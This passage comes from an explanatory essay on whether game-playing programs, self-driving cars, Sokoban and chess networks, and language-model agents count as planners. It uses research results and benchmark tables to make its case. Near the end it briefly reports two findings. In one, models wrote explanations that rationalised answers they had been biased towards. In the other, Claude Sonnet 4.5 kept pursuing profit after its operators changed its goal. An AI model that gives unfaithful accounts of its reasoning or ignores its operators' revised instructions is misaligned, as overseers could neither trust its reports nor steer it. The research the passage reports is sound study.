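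If a system had to be broad to count as a planner, it would also be harder to see that AlphaZero is harmless because its model is narrow. Counting it as a planner makes it natural to ask what would happen if someone gave the same kind of search a broader model. Someone who denied that it plans might look for the explanation in its search, which has no safety feature.

The objection is harder to answer for MuZero, because AlphaZero's simulator at least describes the board, while MuZero's hidden states only need to describe future rewards, values and moves. One could argue that MuZero has learned to predict its own score, which is less than knowing how the game works.

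The Go results count against this. MuZero benefits from searches a hundred times longer than in training, so its hidden states must track whatever determines the result through many possible lines of play. In a game as intricate as Go, that probably includes much of what is on the board, in some form. The evidence from Atari is weaker. Search adds little there, so MuZero could get good results with a network that predicts the score well for familiar play but represents little of what other actions would do.

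Claims about what "MuZero" can model may be confusing because the name can refer to the algorithm or to a program trained with it. The same algorithm learned three board games and 57 video games, but each training run produced a program with a model of only one game. Carlsmith's criteria apply to the trained program. The algorithm's breadth still matters because the range of what such a planner represents depends largely on the environment people train it in.

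## Self-driving cars

Other drivers may react to whatever a self-driving car does, so its designers can't write down all the rules as they can for chess. Carlsmith nevertheless listed "various self-driving cars" beside AlphaZero and MuZero in 2021, adding that this was only his current understanding. He believed such cars combined long-range route planning, like that of Google Maps, with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, but he acknowledged in a footnote that he hadn't investigated this. His description fits one common design well. Since then, companies have moved towards large trained networks, some of which may not compare outcomes.

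### The modular design

In a modular car, engineers divide the driving among several programs:

1. *Perception* turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, with their positions and speeds.
2. *Prediction* estimates where each of the other road users will be over the next few seconds.
3. *Routing* searches a map for a sequence of roads and lanes that leads to the destination.
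4. *Trajectory generation* proposes several ways to drive the next stretch. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point.
5. *Selection* gives each trajectory a number, using a rule called a *cost function*, and picks the one with the lowest cost.

The car starts to follow the chosen trajectory, then repeats the process with new sensor data a fraction of a second later.

Suppose a van has stopped in the road ahead, and the car can either brake or change lane. Its cost function is

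cost = w × collision risk + seconds of delay,

where w is the number of seconds of delay that the car treats as equally bad as a collision.

| Option | Collision risk | Delay | Cost if w = 2,000 | Cost if w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.001 | 4 s | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| Change lane | 0.004 | 1 s | 8 + 1 = 9 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The car brakes if w is 2,000 and changes lane if w is 500. The two options cost the same when w is 1,000. (A real car would need a much higher w and would face much lower risks.)

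A change in the predictions can have the same effect as a change in w. If w is 500 but the prediction program detects a motorcycle approaching in the next lane, the risk of changing lanes might rise to 0.01. The cost function then gives changing lanes a value of 500 × 0.01 + 1 = 6, so the car brakes. This design therefore meets both parts of Carlsmith's definition, because it has a world model in the prediction and trajectory programs and an objective in the cost function.

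### A simple planner against trained networks

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares a planner of this kind with trained networks in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator supplies the exact positions of all road users, so the comparison does not test perception.

The planner PDM-Closed first searches the map for a route. It then predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction. It generates 15 trajectories by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates how the car would follow each one for four seconds, and scores the results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort. It picks the trajectory with the best score, but makes an emergency stop if that trajectory would lead to a collision within two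 seconds.

Each of its 15 proposals comes from an older rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which can also drive a car by itself. IDM sets the car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safe gap. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. On an empty road, a stationary car accelerates at the full rate a. Once the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term cancels the 1 and a moving car slows down. Like a thermostat, the rule responds to present conditions without comparing predicted outcomes, although in nuPlan a search of the map still chooses the route.

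Dauner and colleagues scored each system out of 100 on two kinds of test. In *closed-loop* tests, the system controls the simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next. In *open-loop* tests, it only predicts the trajectory that a human driver took.

| System | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | 77 | 38 |
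| PlanCNN, the trained network that drove best | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open, a small trained network | 54 | 86 |

PDM-Open predicted human driving best, although its only inputs were the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It had no information about other vehicles, so it could not have compared the risks of different manoeuvres. A network can therefore be very good at predicting what a driver will do without taking the driver's reasons into account. In closed-loop tests, PDM-Open's small errors built up until the car sometimes left the road.

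IDM, a fixed rule for following traffic, beat every trained network, so good driving in such a test is poor evidence of planning. Dauner and colleagues got better evidence about PDM-Closed by removing parts of it. Without its predictions of other road users, its score fell from 92 to 86, so those predictions affected how it drove. But 86 is still well above IDM's 77, which suggests that much of the benefit came from trying out several trajectories for its own car.

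PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring rule closely resembled the one nuPlan uses to grade results. It never changes lanes. An early version of a hybrid planner, which combined PDM-Closed with a trained network, won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The hybrid's network adjusts only the later part of each trajectory, which improves the open-loop score but doesn't affect the driving.

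### Harder traffic

Newer tests are less favourable to the simple planner. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 situations from Waymo's recorded data in which cars have to interact, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. They compared PDM-Closed with a policy that maps what a car observes directly to steering and acceleration. This policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with one network controlling all the cars in a scene.

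| Test | PDM-Closed | Trained policy | Hybrid of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan, a harder version of nuPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| The 1,000 interactive situations, with traffic of mixed driving styles | 24.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

In the interactive situations, the policy without a built-in planner scored about twice as high as the planner, PDM-Closed. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to PDM-Closed's caution and its inability to negotiate with other drivers. Its world model contributes to the problem because it predicts the same movements for other road users whatever its own car does, so it can't represent a driver who would make room if the car edged forward.

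The trained policy hardly ever caused a collision in traffic made up of copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high in traffic that followed IDM, because it had learned habits that suited the copies it had trained with.

The hybrid uses PDM-Closed to drive unless all 15 of PDM-Closed's trajectories score zero. If they all do, the hybrid simulates each of the trained policy's highest-ranked actions for one second and chooses the best. As in AlphaZero, a search compares options proposed by a network.

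Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a version of the policy that takes its reward weights as extra inputs. By changing these weights, an engineer can make the same network drive aggressively or cautiously without retraining it. A modular car responds to new reward weights in much the same way, but this network has learned which driving style goes with which weights. An immediate response to new priorities is therefore weaker evidence of planning in a network that was trained on many different priorities.

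Benchmarks that start from camera images are even less informative about planning. NAVSIM, a popular one, scores a trajectory as follows, according to *SimWAM* (2026):

score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC records whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC records whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms measure progress, time to a possible collision, and comfort. All five range from 0 to 1. A trajectory that gets 0.5 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 0.79, but one that causes a collision can score zero regardless of its progress. *DriveFuture* (2026) traces this formula to the scoring rule of the PDM planner. A network can therefore learn to score well on a planner's objective without computing that objective as it drives.

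In the first version of NAVSIM, the system sees one moment of a real drive and proposes a single four-second trajectory, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. A system can therefore do well without revising its plan. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, which gives the system new sensor data after every step, and finds that the two benchmarks require very different amounts of interaction.

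### Networks trained end to end

In 2016, the chip maker Nvidia published a network that turned images from a car's front camera into driving commands. 42how's *End-to-End* describes this network as a forerunner of Tesla's approach. Engineers can train such a network to imitate human drivers by adjusting it whenever its output differs from what the driver did. The drivers may have been planning, but the network can copy their decisions without predicting where each option would lead, just as AlphaZero's network can copy the results of a search.

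In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described a single large network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action. About 30 seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens, which the network reduces to roughly two, one for steering and one for acceleration. It can also output a map of nearby objects or explain a decision in words, but the car doesn't need these outputs to drive. The network can reason at length before acting when necessary, but doing so every time would be too slow.

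Elluswamy said that Tesla gave up its modular design partly because engineers found it hard to write cost functions. He gave the example of a car moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to decide how bad it is to drive through the puddle compared with entering that lane, and the answer depends on how far ahead the car can see. Tesla's network learns such trade-offs from data instead. The network may store them as an objective for comparing outcomes, or only as a learned response of steering around puddles when the road is clear.

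He also showed a Tesla braking for a car that had begun to spin, before that car hit a barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. In his view, the network had to model the bounce. That is possible, but a network that had seen enough accidents might have learned to brake hard whenever a car ahead starts to spin. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look inside the network, as they have done with game-playing programs. Tesla (2026) was still calling its driving software "end-to-end" in June 2026.

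The British company Wayve also trains one large network for the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company wants to spread its costs over "one large intelligence" that it can adapt to different uses. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system", but its writer could not find out how this part works. Wayve has written elsewhere about an "Emergency Reflex". If the name is accurate, that part reacts to danger without planning, but it is still unclear whether the main network plans.

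A self-driving car described as "end-to-end" may or may not plan. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that the term describes a way of training, in which corrections pass back through the whole system from the driving decision to the processing of sensor data. Engineers can train a system this way even if it has separate parts for predicting and choosing. Understanding AI reports that everyone in the industry is moving towards end-to-end designs, while Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sees a shift from monolithic end-to-end systems to modular ones. Both descriptions fit a system with a few large parts that engineers train together.

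### What Waymo describes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. It also describes a slower network, based on Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the slower network can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

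Both networks feed a third, the *World Decoder*, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. These networks are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones with the same structure to reproduce their results. A separate program in the car then checks the trajectories.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects designs that turn pixels directly into steering commands, because their decisions are hard to understand. The company's checking program compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and steps in if one would break a limit or risk a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo takes this approach because even the best AI models still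 hallucinate, and a car can't start again after a mistake.

The check makes Waymo's car at least a limited planner. If the car abandons a trajectory because it would risk a collision, a predicted outcome has changed what the car does. But a car that considers one trajectory and sometimes rejects it does much less planning than one that compares 15. Waymo doesn't explain how many trajectories the World Decoder considers at once or how it chooses one. It also doesn't make clear whether the predictions for other road users change with the trajectory the car is considering.

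A model can predict what might happen without determining what to do, as Sifakis notes. The World Decoder could predict that a cyclist will turn left and output a trajectory that passes on the right without using the prediction to choose the trajectory, because it could have learned both from recorded drives. According to Understanding AI, its training rewards it for matching the action taken in real situations. Waymo also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, which rewards good results, but this can also produce a learned habit rather than planning.

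### World models outside the car

Companies also use the term "world model" for simulators that a car never uses while driving. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates realistic camera and lidar data for situations that its cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can change what the simulated car does and see what happens, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going in a situation where the real car yielded.

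This is a world model in Carlsmith's sense, but Waymo describes it as a tool for training and testing, so outcomes are compared in a data centre before or after the drive. Waymo also uses "world model" for the larger system that underlies its driver, its simulator and the program that grades its driving.

Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight of a car's cameras in response to steering and braking. Elluswamy said that Tesla uses it to replay old failures with newer versions of the driving network, and that it could also support reinforcement learning. He did not say that the car uses the simulator while driving.

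Researchers have built driving systems that plan with a world model. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a simulator based on Waymo's data. At each step, the agent uses a learned world model to predict several possible trajectories, rates them, and combines the best into its next action. Its reward is higher the closer it stays to a human driver's recorded position. This shows that a system can imitate people by choosing actions for their predicted outcomes.

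Predicting the world can also help a network learn to drive. In *SimVTA* (2026), adding video to a system's training raised its NAVSIM score from 89.1 to 91.3. Such an improvement does not show whether the network compares possible futures when it chooses a trajectory.

### Which designs meet the criteria

"Self-driving car" names a job, and only some ways of doing the job involve planning how to drive.

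| Design | Does it choose how to drive by predicted outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Scores several simulated trajectories, like PDM-Closed | Yes |
| Imagines trajectories with a learned model, like the agent of Nachkov and colleagues | Yes |
| Proposes trajectories and checks them separately, like Waymo's car | At least when the check rejects one because of its likely result |
| Turns sensor data into actions in one network, like Tesla's | Unknown, since the network may or may not compare outcomes internally |
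| Follows a fixed rule for keeping its distance, like IDM | No |

Elluswamy lists the route among the inputs to Tesla's network, so the network doesn't have to find it. If another program in the car picks the route with the shortest predicted travel time, the car as a whole is planning, even if it steers purely by habit. Choosing a route is the map-like half of what Carlsmith described, and he considered the model behind it fairly impoverished.

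The goals of these cars also differ in how long they last. Sifakis distinguishes *transient* goals, such as reaching a destination, which end once the car achieves them, from *invariant* goals, such as avoiding collisions, which always apply. A car may keep the goal of avoiding collisions for years, yet look only a few seconds ahead to achieve it. Most kinds of power are not useful over such a short horizon. Carlsmith also doubted that the models in self-driving cars were broad enough for strategic awareness.

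## Game-playing networks without a built-in planner

Outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's driving network compares possible futures, and the same doubt applies to any network that learned to act well without a built-in planner. Games are a good place to study the question because researchers can run thousands of experiments on one network.

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army and fight over a map they can only partly see. AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but its network chooses actions without the tree search that AlphaZero uses. In 2021, Carlsmith considered it an open question whether the network does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them.

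The strategies alone can't show whether the network plans. Building a factory early may not help until minutes later, but a network could learn to do it from experience without planning, just as the delivery robot could learn "take A". Researchers can learn more by changing the game in ways that did not occur in training, or by examining what happens inside the network. They have done both with a much simpler game.

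### Better play with more time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a player who doesn't think ahead may make the level unsolvable with one push into a corner.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban. They used *model-free* training, which rewards good play without giving the network a model of the game or training a separate one. The network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The main version has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries the results over to the next move.

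Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, a question similar to the one Carlsmith addresses with the "close enough" standard. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time.

DRC did well on all three. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to imagine future positions using a learned model. When the researchers trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. They also made DRC wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it could keep computing while the board stayed the same. This raised its success on harder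 levels by about 5%, but a simpler network with memory gained nothing from waiting.

A standard image-processing network without DRC's memory also solved 96% of the ordinary test levels, so DRC's success on new levels is weak evidence of planning. The benefit of extra time is better evidence, because a stored response should be ready immediately. But the network might have used that time for something else, such as finishing its analysis of the board.

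### Reading future moves from the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a DRC network. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose actions influenced by them.

They used *linear probes*, which are simple programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. One probe predicted what would happen the next time a box left a given square. It had five possible answers: up, down, left, right, or never. If g is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square, the probe gives each answer k the score

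w(k) · g,

where w(k) is a list of 32 weights learned for that answer. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that received the network's activity did far better than similar probes that received only the board.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, they first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. After a few more rounds of computation, they showed a longer route that avoided the problem. The predictions also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move, as expected if it was still working out a plan.

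In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and similar probes. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

However, a probe can predict a system's future even if the system doesn't represent that future. The delivery robot with the stored instruction always drives from the depot to the bridge, so anyone who can read "at the depot" from its memory can predict that it will soon be at the bridge. A network's next moves likewise depend on the present position and its policy, so a probe may work out those moves from a convenient description of the position, without finding a plan.

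In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four programs that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model. Chung and colleagues classed DRC as an implicit planner and IMPALA, a standard network, as not planning. They trained a separate network to forecast each program's next five moves, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right.

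After training on 50,000 recorded steps, the forecaster was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the current position and move, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero's search had examined most. Access to a network's internal activity moderately improved forecasts for both DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activity might contain plans, or might describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. Since the second explanation could apply to both networks, the improvement isn't good evidence that DRC plans.

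The moves of DRC and IMPALA could also be forecast by running each network in a learned simulator of the game. When the simulator was accurate, these forecasts were even better than those based on MuZero's plans. A system can therefore be highly predictable whether or not it plans. When the learned model was poor, forecasts based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker generally lost less accuracy than forecasts based on simulation.

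### Changing the network's activity

Researchers get stronger evidence by altering what a probe reads and checking whether behaviour changes to match. If w is the list of weights for "right", Bush and colleagues replace the activity g at a square with

g′ = g + w.

The probe's score for "right" then rises from w · g to w · g + w · w. Since w · w is always positive, the activity now indicates a push to the right more strongly. If the network uses this information to choose its route, it should start pushing the box right.

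They tested this on 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

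The changes worked in 90% to 99% of trials for the player's path and 56% to 81% for the box's route, depending on which layer the researchers altered. Changes of similar size based on random probes worked in about 28% to 34% of trials for the player's path and 4% to 32% for the box's route. After a successful change, the probes often showed a new route on squares that the researchers had not altered. This suggests that the network had formed a different plan, not just made one different move.

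Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, where a wrong push could ruin the solution. Their results show how much success at reading a network's plan can differ from success at changing it.

| What the probe predicts | Reading score out of 100 | Behaviour followed the change, on average | Behaviour followed the change, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movements | 86 | 49% | 83% |
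| Direction of the player's movements | 72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 54 | 5% | 13% |

The reading score falls when a probe misses something or gives a false alarm. The probes for the player's movements and for the next box both score fairly well, yet changing what they read rarely affects what the network does. From the reading scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network uses all of this information to choose its moves.

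The average for box movements is lower partly because the network often did not follow a change that would have left a box stuck. The best-case figure therefore counts a change as successful if the network followed any of the three alternative directions. Its failure to follow such harmful changes is some evidence of planning, since a network that simply acted on the altered numbers would have pushed the box into the wall. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor route, the network usually found a better one.

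A failed change is harder to interpret. The researchers altered only one square at a time, so the rest of the network's activity might have conflicted with the change. The probe may also have picked up the wrong numbers. Researchers later found a more direct way to alter the information about the player's movements, and the success rate rose from 21% to 53%.

Changing a network's internal numbers can alter its behaviour without showing that it plans. Some of these numbers only store the next move, so changing them alters behaviour almost every time. Changing the signal to a robot's wheels would also alter its behaviour, even if the robot acted only on habit. It is better evidence of planning if changing a prediction about a later part of the route also changes an earlier choice.

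### How the network builds a route

The later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced part of the mechanism in the network's weights. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels stand for a direction. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed to the right.

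Suppose a box is on the first square of an empty row and its target is on the fourth. The network builds a route roughly as follows.

1. It marks "right" next to the box and next to the target.
2. Small sets of weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until they meet. Other weights allow the route to turn.
3. If there is a wall in the way, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights carry this number back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
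4. If two routes for the same box remain, each one suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger marks wins.

The weights that extend a route encode part of a push's effect, because they place the next mark where the box would end up. This is part of a world model, although nobody built one into the network. The network also builds the route from both ends, whereas AlphaZero's tree search only searches forwards from the current position.

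Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by repeatedly erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 channels that did not hold routes reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen route channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. In another test, they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network solved a level on a 40 by 40 board even though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

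The description is still partial. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They studied one network in detail, though they found the same main components in four others.

They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network does not search in this sense, because the researchers couldn't find a number that rated each plan. The later study found that the strength of the marks along a route has a similar function, since it determines which parts of the route survive.

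However, these marks are not quite a score for the outcome, because they don't record a route's length. Training penalised every step, so a proper score would be lower for longer routes. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. It is therefore debatable whether the network has an explicit objective. Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't require one, and the network is a good example under that definition because it predicts where pushes lead, discards routes that fail, and acts on what remains. It has no strategic awareness, though, because its model covers only walls, boxes and targets.

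### Planning or many good heuristics?

Before looking inside the network, Bush and colleagues considered whether its apparent planning came from complex learned heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "don't push a box into a corner that isn't a target". A network with enough good rules might play well without working out where its moves lead.

The contrast is less clear than it seems, because the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found also consists of simple rules, such as "if a box will move right from here, mark the next square". As Carlsmith argues, a system built from simple steps can still plan. Whether it does depends on how the steps combine. In this network, the result of each step represents a later position of the box and becomes the starting point for the next step, so an obstacle at the far end of a route can affect the first push. A rule that responds only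 to the squares around a box can't take account of that obstacle.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in several situations. If the network builds routes step by step, extra time should help most when the solution is long, and the 2024 study found that it does. A planner should also change its route when the board changes. Bush and colleagues made walls appear or disappear during play and gave selected examples in which the network formed suitable new routes. These examples show that the network can adapt, but not how often it does.

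Some of the network's behaviour still looks more like habit than planning. Without extra time, it sometimes pushes the first box onto a target too early and makes the level unsolvable. It also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though each step reduces its reward. The 2024 study found that its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable times, and that forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The circles give the network time to plan, but it may not have planned to walk in them. Training could have made circling a habit in positions where its route is incomplete.

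Chess is a harder case. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible future moves, had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the best, but it has no procedure for examining the moves that might follow. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

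This network chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning. But it might make those predictions by recognising patterns that Stockfish's searches have shown to be good. It would then be like a delivery robot that stores an average time for each route but has no map, so it can compare routes but can't work out how a new roadblock would affect them. The designers built the network "without search", but the trained network may or may not look ahead internally.

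In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found that another chess network looks ahead to some extent. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, without its tree search. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe of its internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity on squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

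The network therefore uses information about later moves, at least in such positions. But Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate whether the network can plan more generally. The network could follow one promising line without comparing it with others, and it could rely on pattern recognition in quieter positions. Strong play alone isn't enough to determine how much following a line and recognizing patterns each contribute.

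Under Carlsmith's standard, the difference between planning and having many good heuristics matters only if it affects behaviour. It is most likely to do so in situations unlike those researchers have observed. A network that extends routes step by step should handle many unfamiliar arrangements of walls, while one that relies on separate patterns may fail when none of them fits.

The same methods would be harder to apply to AlphaStar. In Sokoban, researchers could guess that a plan would consist of directions for each square, and the network's own grid matched the board. A plan in StarCraft might concern when to attack, which units to build or what a hidden opponent is doing. A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that AlphaStar doesn't plan, since the first search for a rating of plans in the Sokoban network failed.

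## Language models and the agents built on them

In 2021, Carlsmith was as unsure about language models as he was about AlphaStar. His example was GPT-3, a network OpenAI trained to predict text written by people. He thought such a system might do something close to agentic planning while generating text, but that this would not necessarily be clear from its output alone.

GPT-3 learned only to continue text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and finishing multi-step tasks. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can connect them to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and to stored notes that serve as memory. People usually call the combined system an *agent*.

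In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that existing agents make plans, act on them, are coherent enough to carry them out, and care about some outcomes, at least in weak forms. He expects future agents to meet these conditions too, because companies want systems that can run an experiment or finish a week-long coding project. But he makes the claim about existing agents in a footnote, without going through the evidence.

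Planning could happen inside the network as it produces each word, in the reasoning the model writes, or in the program around the model. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since a network that never looks ahead could still be part of an agent that does.

### Inside the network

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through its layers once, which researchers call a *forward pass*. Nobody has built a search into it, so if the model looks ahead during this pass, training must have produced the ability, as it did in the Sokoban network.

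Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming poetry. They broke the network's activity into *features*, patterns that each stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word. In an example from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it" and the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

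When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes become active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. A model with no foresight could write most of that line before looking for a rhyme, but by then few words might fit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme Claude had prepared and activated those for another word, the line ended differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect. The model therefore uses the information it stores at the line break, which a probe alone could not have shown.

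*What's the plan?* (2026) compared several language models and found planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But choosing a rhyme early is not quite the same as planning a line, because the words leading up to the rhyme might have been the same whichever rhyme the model chose.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter standard. It counts a model as planning only if a single internal representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, a model completing the sentence "Someone who checks a company's books is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Some models pass because their features for "accountant" cause them to write "an", and removing those features changes what they write. A model would fail if it wrote "an" without any influence from such features and only then selected a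 word beginning with a vowel.

The results for couplets were weaker. Models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering a model towards a particular word elicited some planning, and this worked better in larger models.

Under Carlsmith's definition, these models do a little planning about text. They represent which words can lead to a given ending, and they choose some words for that reason. But the outcome they plan for is only a few words away and is part of the text itself. A model could plan every rhyme in a love poem without predicting anything about its reader. Newer models may look further ahead in a single pass than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but they have less need to because they can write their plans down.

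### In the written reasoning

Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so it can use written reasoning as working memory. It can list three options, write down where each would lead, and compare these predictions when it chooses. If the choice depends on the comparison, the model is searching, much as AlphaZero does with its tree.

The text might instead justify a choice the model has already made. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer. The models frequently wrote explanations that rationalised that answer, and later work found the same problem in newer reasoning models. *What's the plan?* treats this as evidence of planning inside the network, since the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the explanation. The experiments are evidence that the answer came first, but the model could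 have picked it up from the researchers' prompt without predicting any outcomes.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's decision they could read from its internal activity before and after it reasoned. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through a grid to a goal. They then trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from that activity.

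The best decoder correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. The move therefore seems to have been partly determined before the reasoning, which then made it more definite or changed it.

For longer plans, by contrast, the decoder did worse after the reasoning than before it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the overall layout to the next step. Before the reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But guessing is easy to beat. A decoder that could read only that the goal was to the right could predict "right" five times and often be correct, even if the model had not planned a route.

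These measurements do not show whether the model would have moved differently if it had written something else. A more direct test is to run the same model with and without written reasoning. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with an agent that managed a simulated investment fund. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to make minimising emissions its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit without written reasoning, but was usually able to switch with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in both cases.

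Written reasoning can therefore change what a model does, although some models can do the same task without it. This kind of test treats the reasoning as a single block. To find out whether one step matters, a researcher could change "the bridge is shut" to "the bridge is open" in the reasoning and see whether the model's route changes.

### In the surrounding program

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) calls the program around a model a *harness*. The harness runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model requests, selects the information the model receives, and stores what is needed later. The harnesses of coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let a model read and edit files, run commands and test software.

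Suppose the delivery company asks a coding agent to repair its scheduling software, which crashes whenever the bridge is closed. The agent might take the following steps.

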